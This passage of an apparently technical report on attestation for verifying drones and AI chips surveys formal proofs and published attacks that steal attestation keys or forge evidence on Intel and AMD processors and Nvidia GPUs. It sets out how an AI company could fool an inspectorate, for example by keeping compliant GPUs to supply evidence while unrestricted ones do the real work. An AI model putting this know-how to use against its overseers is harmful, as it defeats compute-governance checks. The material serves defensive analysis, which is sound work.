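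The proposed replacement also lacked a finished proof in April 2026, when Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* described it as still undergoing formal analysis. The responsible IETF working group, SEAT, had not settled on one approach by late summer. *SEAT Architecture* (Ritz, 2026), a July draft, covers attestation during the handshake, after it, and both combined. The rival draft for attestation during the handshake, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Reddy, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026), reached its sixth revision in August. Sardar and colleagues object that the draft's report data still contains nothing derived from a shared secret.

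Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a compromise called TLSLatch in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. It attests that the server's current *gʸ* came from inside the protected virtual machine and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. Existing applications and TLS libraries need no changes. Small requests finished 57% to 66% sooner than with an existing gateway that wraps one TLS connection inside another.

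They also identify an attack that does not require stealing a key from the protected machine. An attacker who has the service's ordinary TLS credentials and owns a genuine protected machine that the client's policy accepts can use that machine to receive the data. A state with its own stock of approved chips would be in that position.

For the drone, tying the evidence to the connection would stop a middleman from collecting tokens meant for an approved controller, but an owner could still keep that controller on a workbench and pass the tokens on.

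### SPDM, for components in one machine

An AI server contains processors, accelerators and network cards from different companies, each with its own firmware. The *Security Protocol and Data Model* (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF, lets one component check another before sending it data. The requesting component asks for a certificate, sends a nonce and receives signed measurements. The two can then open an encrypted session, using either certificates or a key they already share.

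Cas Cremers, Alexander Dax and Aurora Naska modelled SPDM 1.2 in Tamarin. Their first analysis, published in 2023, treated the protocol's modes separately. They then combined them in one model, described in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, and Tamarin found an attack that mixes messages from two modes:

1. The attacker starts a session with the key-exchange message of the certificate mode.
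2. The device expects the attacker to prove its identity with a signature.
3. The attacker instead sends the closing message of the shared-key mode, which contains no signature.
4. The device accepts the session, although the attacker has neither an approved certificate nor the shared key.

The researchers carried out the attack on SPDM's reference software, and DMTF rated its severity 9. They also designed a fix and proved in Tamarin that the corrected protocol prevents this mixing of modes. DMTF adopted the fix in the software and the standard.

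In a drone with its proof checker on one chip and its motor control on another, an attacker on the wire between them could pose as the checker and send commands if the chips used a vulnerable version of SPDM with both modes switched on. Analysing either mode alone would not reveal this attack, so a certifier should ask for a proof that covers every mode the device supports.

### DICE\*, a verified program

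Proofs about programs address faults like Cocos AI's acceptance of empty report data. In 2021, Zhe Tao and colleagues published DICE\*, a verified implementation of the DICE start-up scheme for small chips. They wrote it in F\*, a language in which programmers can prove properties of their code, and translated it to C.

The proofs for DICE\* show that the code computes the right measurements, keys and certificates, and that it never reads or writes outside its own memory. They also show that its sequence of instructions and memory accesses does not depend on secrets, which protects against timing and cache attacks. Much of the work went into certificates, whose intricate format unverified code often handles wrongly. DICE\* ran on an ordinary STM32 microcontroller, with little or no increase in code size or start-up time over an unverified version.

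A proof like this would rule out firmware that takes a correct measurement and then overwrites it with a false one. That guarantee still depends on the translation to C, the C compiler and the chip's lock on its secret all working correctly.

### A machine-checked proof against forgery

ProVerif and Tamarin treat signatures as unforgeable. In *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve*, Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025) tried to connect attestation to the security of the signature scheme, using SSProve, a library for cryptographic proofs in the Rocq theorem prover.

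Their method compares two systems. The real one checks signatures with the public key. The ideal one keeps a list of every signature that the genuine device has made and accepts nothing else. An attacker's *advantage* is how much better than chance it can tell the two apart, and an attacker who could forge a signature would notice the difference immediately. Zain and colleagues proved that

> advantage against attestation ≤ advantage against signatures

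so attestation adds no new way to forge. They then proved that the advantage against signatures is exactly zero, which sounds stronger than it is. In that part of the proof, the system checks only signatures that the genuine device has just made. The proof therefore needs only the fact that genuine signatures pass.

Security is harder to prove when the attacker can submit its own signatures, and Zain and colleagues report that they could not prove it in SSProve. The proof would require a scheme that accepts exactly the signatures on the list, with no chance of a lucky guess, and no real scheme does that. The inequality is useful, but the claim that attestation is secure against forgery still depends on an unproved assumption about signatures.

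They also assume that no two inputs have the same hash, which is not strictly true of any real hash function. And they assume the device's state never changes, which leaves out malware that arrives after start-up.

### Copland and the order of measurements

A device with several layers of software needs a plan for which component measures which. In 2019, John Ramsdell and colleagues introduced Copland, a language for writing such plans with a precise meaning. A Copland phrase specifies which component measures what, where, and in which order, and which component signs the result. Copland's designers defined the events that each phrase produces and proved in Coq (now Rocq) that running a phrase respects the order it specifies.

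Suppose a scanner in the drone's operating system hashes the running checker, and a small protected program hashes the scanner. If the scanner runs first, malware can make it report the approved hash for an altered checker, then repair the scanner before the protected program hashes it, so that both measurements look correct.

If the protected program takes its measurement first, malware has to corrupt either the scanner in the short interval between the two measurements or the protected program. Later work by Paul Rowe and colleagues automatically lists the ways an attacker could escape detection under a given plan. Engineers can use this list to compare plans, but they have to judge whether a fast attack or a deep one is realistic on the actual device.

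### Arm CCA and Intel TDX

Large processors have much more firmware to verify. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) runs protected virtual machines called *realms*, and a small firmware monitor controls access to their memory. In 2022, Xupeng Li and colleagues proved in Coq that an early version of this monitor prevents hostile software outside a realm, including the hypervisor, from reading or changing the realm's data. The proof covers C and assembly code and allows for several processors running at once, but it assumes the hardware behaves as Arm describes.

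In 2024, Muhammad Usama Sardar, Thomas Fossati and colleagues modelled the whole attestation sequence for both CCA and Intel's TDX, from installing keys at the factory through initialising the machine to the exchange with the verifier. For TDX, including the initialisation step revealed violations of integrity, freshness and secrecy under Intel's list of trusted components. A model of the final exchange alone would have missed them. A user of TDX may therefore need to trust more components than Intel lists.

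### Attacks outside the models

Formal analysis found errors in attested TLS, SPDM and the description of what TDX users must trust. In each case, a model included something that earlier reviews had left out, such as a second protocol mode or a start-up phase. Most of these models still leave out attacks that matter greatly for an enforcement device.

Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) used Tamarin in *PRA-TLS* to check a protocol that attests an application along with the enclave it calls. They assume no attacker compromises the firmware, bootloader, Linux kernel or measuring program. That may be reasonable for a well-run server, but a drone's owner controls all four. Gu and colleagues assume nobody can forge evidence that the client would accept.

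De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, forged attestation reports on Intel TDX using a cheap device, attached to the server's memory, that silently discards writes. Protocol models have no step that corresponds to a lost memory write.

Sardar and colleagues point out that CVE-2026-33697 has a higher severity score than other recent attacks on confidential computing, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the field's weakest links. The scores are poor evidence for this. TEE.fail has no score, because chip makers treat physical attacks as out of scope.

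Sardar and colleagues included a leaked server TLS key in their model. Tying evidence to the connection's secrets still protects the client after that leak. This protection fails if the attestation key leaks, because the attacker can then sign evidence containing any value, including one from the attacker's own connection.

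## Extracted keys and forged evidence on server processors

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign false evidence without running the approved software. Researchers have repeatedly extracted such keys from Intel and AMD processors since 2018, and more recently they have forged evidence without learning the key. If an AI company had to run proof checkers in its data centres, many of the checkers would probably run on servers with these processors, and the company would own the servers.

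### How Intel and AMD processors sign evidence

Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an *enclave*, and its TDX protects a whole virtual machine. Both rely on the same chain of signatures:

1. Intel issues a certificate for a key in the processor, the *Provisioning Certification Key* (PCK).
2. An enclave that Intel wrote uses the PCK to sign an attestation key.
3. When a verifier asks for evidence, the processor produces a report with the measurement and the nonce.
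4. A second Intel enclave, the *Quoting Enclave*, checks that the report came from the same machine and signs it with the attestation key.

AMD's SEV-SNP protects virtual machines. The *AMD Secure Processor*, a small Arm core inside each chip, measures a virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report with the *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key* (VCEK). The verifier uses the chip's identifier to download a certificate for that key from AMD.

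The VCEK depends on a root secret in the chip and on the firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that the chip hashes the root secret many times, but fewer times for newer firmware. In simplified form, the seed for version *v* is

> *s*ᵥ = the root secret, hashed 255 − *v* times

Version 10 receives a seed hashed 245 times, and version 11 receives one hashed 244 times. Someone who steals the seed for version 10 would have to reverse the hash function to forge a report from version 11, but anyone who steals the root secret can compute the seed for every version.

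If the AI company extracts a PCK from one of its servers, it can create an attestation key on a laptop, sign that key with the PCK, and use the attestation key to sign any measurement. The forged evidence passes all four of the testing institute's checks. The certificate comes from Intel, and the signature is valid. The nonce is correct because the company received it with the challenge, and the measurement is correct because the company copied it from the list of approved values. Any other verifier that relies on Intel's certificates would accept evidence forged this way.

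Accepting evidence only from registered processors doesn't prevent this, because the company can extract keys from the servers that it has registered.

### Keys taken between 2018 and 2021

The first theft of an SGX attestation key needed only software. Processors save time by executing some instructions before permission checks finish, and they discard the results if the checks fail. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, the fast memory inside the processor. In 2018 Jo Van Bulck and colleagues' Foreshadow attack used these traces to read the Quoting Enclave's key. Intel repaired the leak with new microcode, the processor's internal software, and replaced the keys. In 2020 Stephan van Schaik and colleagues' SGAxe attack extracted attestation keys through another leak, in the processor's internal buffers, on machines that had all of Intel's fixes at the time.

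Robert Buhren and colleagues reported in *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) that firmware faults in the secure processor behind AMD's original SEV let them extract the chip's endorsement key. That key never changed and nobody could revoke it, so an attacker could install the old firmware, take the key and forge reports for the repaired version. AMD responded with the versioned key in SEV-SNP.

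In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) also defeated the versioned key. They briefly disturbed the chip's supply voltage while the secure processor was starting, which made it accept firmware that AMD had not signed. They used a microcontroller that cost about $30 and a flash programmer that cost about $12. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD server processors that then supported SEV and yielded valid keys for every firmware version. As proof, they published signatures over their paper's title that anyone can check with public keys from AMD's own server.

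Attackers needed physical access to only one AMD processor, which could be their own. With the key extracted from it, they could pose as a legitimate destination for a customer's virtual machine and receive it from a server they had never touched.

Five years later, Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from Milan, the third of those generations, using only software. Their attack starts from a flaw, which AMD disclosed in 2021, in the chip's permanent, factory-written code. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a flaw that was already public. That reply is hard to accept, because versioned keys were meant to make old flaws harmless once the owner had installed an update. A verifier can no longer tell whether a Milan processor produced a report, even if the report lists the latest firmware.

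### Why server memory encryption is weak

Most of the later physical attacks exploit the way that server processors encrypt memory. The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to the memory modules, roughly as

> ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

This encryption is *deterministic*, meaning the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. Someone watching the traffic can't decrypt it, but can see when a value recurs at an address. The encryption also lacks *freshness*, which means the processor can't distinguish the latest data at an address from an older version. If an attacker puts an old ciphertext back at its address, it decrypts correctly to the old data.

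The first version of SGX had neither weakness. According to *Obelix* (2025), it protected so little memory that it could keep a fresh nonce for each encryption. Intel gave up these nonces to protect far more memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports an increase from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

To detect when an attacker has restored old data, a processor could keep an eight-byte counter for every 64-byte block of memory and change it at each write. For 1 terabyte, the counters would take up 128 gigabytes, which would not fit inside the processor. If they were kept in ordinary memory, an attacker could restore the old counters along with the old data. The processor would therefore have to check them against a tree of further values, with the top of the tree inside the chip. If each value covered eight below it, the tree would have 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for 1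 terabyte, and a single read might require checks at several levels.

That is a lot of delay to impose on every cloud customer to stop an attacker who uses a circuit board. Sakurai, who notes that Intel discontinued the older design partly because of its performance, does not expect a robust hardware fix soon.

### BadRAM, WireTap and Battering RAM

In 2024 researchers forged SEV-SNP attestation reports without extracting a key. A memory module reports its size to the processor at start-up, and the BadRAM attack made it report a false one. Two addresses then led to the same place in memory, so a write to an ordinary address could change protected data. The attack in De Meulemeester and Wilke's *BadRAM* (2025) required physical access to the module once and about $10 of equipment. Intel's SGX and TDX already checked for such duplicate addresses. CyberInsider reported that AMD responded with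 firmware that checks the memory during start-up. Some manufacturers leave the chip that stores the module's size unlocked. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) explains that an attacker with full control of the software could carry out the attack on those modules without physical access.

Two *memory interposers*, circuits placed between a processor and its memory to observe or disturb the traffic, appeared the following year. One of them, WireTap, only observed the traffic. It cost about $1,000 and recovered the Quoting Enclave's signing key by exploiting the repeated ciphertexts, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. With that key, an attacker could pose as genuine SGX hardware.

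Battering RAM cost less than $50 and altered memory traffic. Like BadRAM, it created duplicate memory addresses, but only after start-up, once AMD's new check had finished. Keysight (2025) reports that it let an attacker read and write the contents of SGX enclaves and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. KU Leuven (2025), where some of the researchers work, said that anyone with access to the motherboard, such as maintenance staff, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

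Both interposers worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. The newest servers use DDR5, which is faster and harder to tap. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, showed that the newer hardware had not solved the problem.

### TEE.fail: a key from an up-to-date machine

Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for watching server memory at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000, using second-hand instruments, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Their interposer was the first to observe DDR5 server memory. They still needed control of the server's operating system to direct the relevant data to the one memory channel they could watch.

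TEE.fail extracted a PCK from an Intel server. Like the timing attack on TPMs, it targeted the secret number used to generate each elliptic-curve signature. It recovered that number from repeated ciphertexts and needed to observe only one signature. The enclave's code was working as Intel intended, but its calculations used the same values more than once, and the encryption made the repetition visible.

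Intel's attestation service rated the server "UpToDate", its best rating, which indicates that the machine has the current security fixes. Chuang and colleagues could therefore sign false SGX and TDX evidence that would pass even a strict verifier. They demonstrated the consequences on BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. A dishonest operator could read BuilderNet's secret settings and profit from other people's pending transactions undetected.

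Protecting only the keys that sign evidence would not have been enough. The researchers took the private key of a machine on the Secret blockchain directly from an enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. They also took signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest servers. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertexts from hostile software, but it did not prevent this attack because an interposer reads them from the wires.

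The result most relevant to AI chips concerns Nvidia's GPUs, which produce their own attestation evidence. A customer's program runs partly on the main processor and partly on the GPU, so the customer must check both. In the software the researchers attacked, the protected virtual machine on the main processor connected the GPU's evidence to the customer's work. Once the researchers could forge the virtual machine's evidence, they could present evidence from a GPU in another computer as their own.

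They did this with a notebook service for programmers and a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection. The GPU evidence was genuine, so a stricter check of Nvidia's signature would not have helped.

An AI company could use the same trick against an inspectorate by keeping a few compliant GPUs to supply evidence and doing its real work on GPUs whose restrictions it had removed. A register of GPUs would limit this, but the inspectorate would still have to establish which GPU did which work, and it was supposed to learn that from the virtual machine's evidence.

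### DDRop: a false measurement with a genuine signature

DDRop, an attack disclosed in September 2026, forges attestation evidence without revealing any keys. De Meulemeester and colleagues used it to start a virtual machine with software of their choice on an Intel TDX server and replace its recorded measurement with that of an approved virtual machine. When a verifier asked for evidence, Intel's firmware signed the false measurement with the processor's genuine key.

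The attack exploits the lack of freshness. When the processor sends new data to memory, the interposer can discard the write, and the processor later reads the old data as if they were new. TDX's firmware keeps tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach, and it clears every new table before use. The researchers made this clearing fail, which left entries of their choosing in the table. Their virtual machine could then reach the memory where TDX records its measurement.

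The parts for each DDRop interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, not counting assembly or design research. Someone has to open the server once to install the board, which can take only minutes, and software then carries out the attack. TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first interposer to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones had only read data.

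In TDX's default mode, DDRop also let the researchers switch someone else's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. An optional TDX mode with stronger integrity checks prevents this because each virtual machine has its own encryption key. It doesn't prevent the forged measurement, since the attacker's virtual machine is tampering with records under its own key. An inspectorate would therefore gain much less from the stronger mode than a hospital would, because the company under inspection wants to falsify the measurement of its own virtual machine.

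An unannounced inspection could find a DDRop board, because the board has to be in the server when the false virtual machine starts and can't be removed while the server is running. A company that has extracted a PCK, however, can remove its equipment and keep signing with the key. Seals applied after the extraction wouldn't stop this, because the company already has the key.

Neither method would be expensive on a large scale. Boards for a thousand servers would cost about $159,000 plus labour, and a company could use one set of TEE.fail equipment on one server after another.

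### The vendors' threat models

A *threat model* is a statement of which attackers a product should withstand. Intel and AMD both exclude attackers who tamper with the hardware, and their responses to these attacks mostly follow that line:

| Attack | Access | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Software | Intel issued new microcode and keys |
| First attack by Buhren and colleagues (2019) | Software | AMD introduced versioned keys |
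| SGAxe (2020) | Software | Intel issued new microcode and keys |
| One Glitch (2021) | Physical | AMD acknowledged it but made no official statement |
| BadRAM (2024) | Brief physical, sometimes software | AMD added a memory check at start-up |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Intel called it out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |
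| Shen and Qin (2026) | Software | AMD saw no need for action |
| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical | Intel and AMD coordinated the disclosure |

AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announced that the company would release no mitigation for Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position on TEE.fail four weeks later, as did Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).

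The position is defensible for ordinary cloud computing, because a customer can read the threat model before buying and can usually trust a large provider not to attack its own machines. But the companies have advertised more protection than their threat models cover. Buhren and Krachenfels quote AMD's early claim that even a malicious administrator at a data centre could not access the data in a customer's virtual machine. The vendors now take this to cover an administrator who attacks through software, but not one who physically tampers with the server.

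Some recent attacks don't require opening the server's case. *RMPocalypse*, *BreakFAST* and *Mior* (2026) each describe a way to defeat SEV-SNP's attestation with control of the host's software, though AMD says SEV-SNP can withstand an attacker who has that control. In *Mior*, the host misdirects the secure processor's own reads and writes during start-up, so that the processor passes its checks but leaves important protections uninitialised. The host can then forge valid reports. These are defects in particular products, and vendors can repair some of them, but they still weaken the argument that an attacker has to tamper with the hardware.

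Under an enforcement regime, the server's owner may be the adversary, and Intel and AMD both say in writing that their processors do not withstand an owner who tampers with the hardware. An inspectorate that accepted TDX or SEV-SNP evidence alone from an AI company would be relying on a guarantee that both vendors have expressly declined to give. Under a treaty, the adversary could be a state, which could easily have afforded even the old estimate of $170,000.

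Vendors' advice about correct configuration also helps only when the owner wants a secure machine. In March 2026 a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies reported extracting a key that protects each chip's SGX key on Gemini Lake, a line of Intel processors for cheap computers. TDX was unaffected. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked the latest fixes and the recommended write protection, and said it would change how its attestation service rates these processors. But an owner who wants the key can choose to leave the write protection off.

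De Meulemeester and Wilke name two thorough remedies for attacks on memory. One is stronger encryption, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned. The other is to build the memory into the same package as the processor, which makes an interposer much harder to attach but limits the amount of memory and rules out later upgrades.

Those limits could be easier to accept on a drone than on a cloud server, because the drone's proof checker handles short proofs and might fit in the 512 megabytes that the first version of SGX could protect, or in memory on the same chip. The manufacturer would still have to defend the chip's power supply, which Buhren and Krachenfels attacked. Foreshadow also extracted its key from a processor whose memory encryption was sound, so memory encryption alone would not protect the drone's keys.

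## Revoking keys and restoring trust after a break

When someone has copied a drone's attestation key, the copy keeps working until verifiers refuse it. *Revocation* is the declaration that a key or software version is no longer acceptable. How much the aviation authority has to revoke depends on what has failed:

| What has failed | What the authority withdraws | Which drones stop passing |
|---|---|---|
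| One drone's key | That key's certificate | One |
| A firmware version | The keys that belong to that version | All that have not updated |
| A processor generation | Every certificate for that generation | All with that processor, permanently |
| A manufacturer's root key | The root certificate | All from that manufacturer |
| The proof checker | Its reference value | All that have not updated |

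The testing institute learns that a certificate has been withdrawn from a *revocation list*, a list of the serial numbers of withdrawn certificates, signed by their issuer. The list has an expiry date because otherwise an attacker who blocked the institute's downloads could keep it using an old list forever. A revocation list doesn't help when the root key is stolen, because the thief can sign a list that shows no withdrawn certificates, so the institute has to delete the root certificate from its own software.

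Revocation can also take effect late. In the passport model, a drone carries a signed result from the institute and can keep using it until it expires. If results last 24 hours, a drone with a revoked key could fly for up to another day.

### Intel's recovery process

Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, a study first released in 2022 and better known as SGX.Fail, describe how Intel restores trust in SGX after an attack:

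1. Intel writes new microcode and raises its security version number.
2. Motherboard makers put the microcode into a firmware update, and the owner installs it.
3. When the machine restarts, the processor derives new keys from its built-in secrets and the new version number.
4. Intel declares the old version out of date.

A processor can derive keys for its current version and earlier ones, but not for later ones. A patched machine can therefore still read its old files. Neither an unpatched machine nor a thief who copied only an old key can produce the new keys.

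For newer processors, Intel signs a table that assigns a label to each version. The verifier downloads the table and looks up the version in the device's certificate. The main labels are:

| Label | Meaning | Older name |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | Has the fixes for all the flaws that Intel counts | TRUSTED |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The attested program needs its own defences | SW_HARDENING_NEEDED |
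| ConfigurationNeeded | The owner may need to change a setting | CONFIGURATION_NEEDED |
| OutOfDate | Lacks a fix for a known flaw | GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE |
| Revoked | Not trustworthy | GROUP_REVOKED |

The institute needs more than a label to decide whether to accept a device. If the label is SWHardeningNeeded, for example, the institute also has to know whether this version of the proof checker includes the defences.

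AMD's keys also depend on the firmware version, but AMD leaves more of the decision to the verifier. Its certificates give a chip's identifier and firmware version, and the institute sets the lowest version it will accept, usually after reading AMD's security bulletins. If the institute misses a bulletin, it will keep accepting vulnerable machines. Both companies' methods fail if an attacker obtains the secret that the processor derives its keys from, as Shen and Qin did with AMD's Milan processors.

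### How long vulnerable machines stayed trusted

Van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every firmware update they could find from six manufacturers and looked for patches for six SGX flaws. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to offer a patch for half of its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures understate the delay because they leave out products that never received a patch and the time owners took to install one.

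Microsoft released patches for half of the flaws within a week, but Windows loads microcode too late in start-up to change the version number, so a machine patched this way still failed attestation. Intel has since introduced a way for operating systems to raise the number on newer platforms without an update from the motherboard maker.

Intel's own relabelling could be slower than the patches. On 9 August 2022, it disclosed two groups of flaws, one of which allowed an attack called ÆPIC Leak that reads data from enclaves. Two months later, affected machines were still labelled TRUSTED, and Intel planned to change the label by 7 March 2023, 210 days after the disclosure. After van Schaik and colleagues reported what they could do in the meantime, Intel moved the date for some platforms to 29 November 2022. It did not relabel popular servers and desktops until January 2023.

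The researchers had used the delay to break into Secret, a blockchain that keeps its transactions private inside SGX enclaves. They bought an ordinary HPE server with a vulnerable processor and registered it with the network, which accepted it because attestation succeeded. They then extracted a 32-byte seed that every enclave on the network shared. The seed had not changed since the network launched in 2020, so it could decrypt every private transaction made since then. The researchers decrypted only their own. Replacing the server's attestation key would not have made the transactions private again.

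Their other case was PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs. Its maker accepted machines that Intel had correctly labelled GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, presumably because many customers would not update their firmware. The researchers could therefore use Foreshadow, the 2018 attack, to extract attestation keys and eventually the keys that decrypt the discs.

### Why a stolen key is hard to notice

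A signature made with a stolen key can't be distinguished from one made by the original device, which keeps working normally. The institute may learn of the theft only if someone publishes the key, as has happened with Android phones, or if two devices using the key report from different places at once. An owner who stole the key from their own drone can avoid both kinds of exposure.

Anonymous signatures make stolen keys even harder to detect. Older SGX processors use Enhanced Privacy ID, a scheme similar to direct anonymous attestation. In its most private mode, a thousand fake devices could share one stolen key without anyone noticing.

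### Any certified key, or only named devices

Suppose an AI company has to run the certified checker on 1,000 servers. If the institute accepts any certified key without counting how often each appears, a single stolen key can be used to sign for all 1,000.

Now suppose that the institute keeps a register of the 1,000 servers and allows each one a single live session, meaning one open connection that the server has to renew with fresh evidence. With *k* stolen keys, the company can fake at most *k* servers:

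> 1 stolen key: 1 / 1,000 = 0.1% of the servers
>
> 1,000 stolen keys: all of them

A false server using a stolen key can't open a session while the genuine registered server is connected. If the company disconnects the genuine server, the false one can take its place, but the total stays the same.

The institute has to enforce the limit itself, because software on the server can't do so reliably. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) found 14 of 72 SGX programs vulnerable to *forking*, in which an attacker runs copies of a program with different histories. A hardware counter that only goes up can reveal that someone has restored a program to an earlier state, but it doesn't prevent two copies from running side by side.

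A register raises the cost of cheating but may not make it prohibitive. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the TEE.fail attack at about 15 minutes per machine. At that rate, 1,000 servers would take

> 1,000 × 0.25 hours = 250 hours

or about six working weeks with one set of equipment, not counting the time needed to open each server. That is a serious obstacle for a thief in someone else's data centre but a manageable job for a company in its own. The same article quotes a recommendation from the researchers behind WireTap, who advise networks not to admit arbitrary machines on the strength of attestation alone.

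### Flaws that no update can repair

Microcode can't add freshness to a processor's memory encryption, and AMD can't rewrite the permanent code in its Milan chips. Intel's labels don't reflect the first problem, because physical attacks are outside its threat model. An authority worried about physical attacks by owners therefore needs its own list of acceptable processors, which may be much shorter than the manufacturer's.

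The inspectorate could revoke the whole generation of processors, or accept them only where someone other than the owner guards them. On Intel servers, a factory reset cancels old ownership endorsements. If the inspectorate endorses only the new identifier, it can then reject evidence forged under the old one. This helps only if the key theft is over and the server is now under guard. An owner who still has access can extract the new key in another 15 minutes.

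### Grounding the fleet or allowing forgery

Suppose 10,000 drones use the same processor model and a researcher publishes a way to steal its attestation keys. If the authority revokes the vulnerable version that day, it grounds all of them, including those that carry medicine. If it waits 52 days, half of the affected products may have a patch, based on SGX.Fail's figure for the typical PC manufacturer, but any owner who wants to cheat will have had that long to copy a key.

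Intel faces the same choice and leaves part of it to its customers. A verifier can use an early version of the label table, which generally changes on the day Intel discloses a flaw, or a standard version, which changes later and gives owners time to patch. An enforcement authority should normally use the early table, but it need not treat every out-of-date drone alike. It could bar these drones from flying near airports at once, inspect those with the most dangerous cargo over the next month, and then ground them all.

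A record of past attestations would help in deciding which drones to trust. *SGX threat models* describes a public log that can prove a machine had installed its patches before a certain date. A drone that updated before the attack became public is safer to trust than one that updated afterwards, though the attacker may have known of the flaw for years.

The grace period also creates bad incentives. A manufacturer whose drones carry half a country's parcels can expect the authority to hesitate before revoking its keys, so it has less reason to pay for better hardware. Revocation also lets a saboteur ground a large fleet by publishing one key, if many drones share it. Giving each drone its own key avoids this.

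Under a treaty on AI chips, a state that controls the chip maker could disable its rival's data centres by revoking their certificates on the pretext that it had found a flaw. The parties would probably want to agree in advance on what evidence justifies revocation, how much notice to give and whose signatures to require.

### A drone in flight

A device *fails closed* if it stops when it can't obtain approval, and *fails open* if it keeps operating. The owner of a drone that fails open can easily abuse this by removing the antenna so that the drone never receives a revocation. But a drone that fails closed by cutting power to its motors will fall and could hit people below.

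After a revocation, a drone that hasn't taken off should fail closed by keeping its motors off. A drone already in flight should switch to a small certified routine that lands it or flies it to a safe place. That routine can't depend on the main checker, because a flaw in the checker may have caused the revocation. Even if the developers fix the flaw within an hour, as Lean's once did, a drone can't safely replace its checker in flight.

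The lifetime of the tokens that keep a drone's hardware working can determine how quickly revocation takes effect. If a flight takes 20 minutes and each token lasts 30, the drone can finish a normal flight without radio contact, and revocation takes effect within half an hour. A shorter token would stop cheats sooner, but network failures would force down more drones that follow the rules. It would also make jamming more effective, since an attacker wouldn't have to block the radio for as long to make a drone land. The drone can't distinguish jamming from a broken server or an owner who has unplugged the antenna, so it has to respond to all three the same way.

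An AI chip can fail closed more easily. If it saves its work regularly, an interruption wastes time and money but usually doesn't endanger anyone. But a chip that runs something urgent, such as a hospital's monitoring system, would need a backup.

### When the signature algorithm fails

Everything so far assumes that forging a signature requires the private key. If mathematicians, an AI system or a quantum computer found a way to forge one without it, an attacker could use public information alone to forge evidence from any drone, as well as the manufacturer's certificates and revocation lists.

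The usual repair, a firmware update, would fail too. Devices accept new firmware if it has a valid signature, and they often check that signature with a key and algorithm fixed in the chip at the factory. Once anyone can forge signatures of that type, the check can't distinguish the manufacturer's emergency update from an attacker's. Someone has to replace the chip, and a drone or industrial machine may stay in service for a decade or more.

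Designs with a shared key, such as VRASED, are less exposed to a break in public-key cryptography because their message authentication codes rely on hash functions.

*Post-quantum* signatures rely on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. ML-DSA, one of several such schemes standardised by the American standards body NIST, uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. At its highest strength, an ML-DSA signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The smallest chips in VRASED's class have 4,096 bytes of working memory, so they would have to process the signature in pieces.

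Hash-based signatures are a more cautious choice for the key that approves firmware. They are large, and some versions require the manufacturer never to reuse a one-time key, but their security depends only on the hash function, which attestation needs anyway. A drone with such a key in silicon could later receive a new attestation algorithm through a trustworthy update.

### The warnings of December 2026

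On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had discovered flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so fixing a program's code would not remove them. The two companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

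Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms or say whether the weaknesses concern signatures, encryption or both. Their advice to switch to standards with different mathematics suggests that the problem is in today's public-key methods, which would include those that sign most attestation evidence. The advice doesn't show that anyone can forge a TPM quote or an Intel certificate, or how soon someone might.

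*Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had already advised on 2 December that priority go to firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which attestation depends on, because they may be impossible to update after purchase. New American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order has also moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

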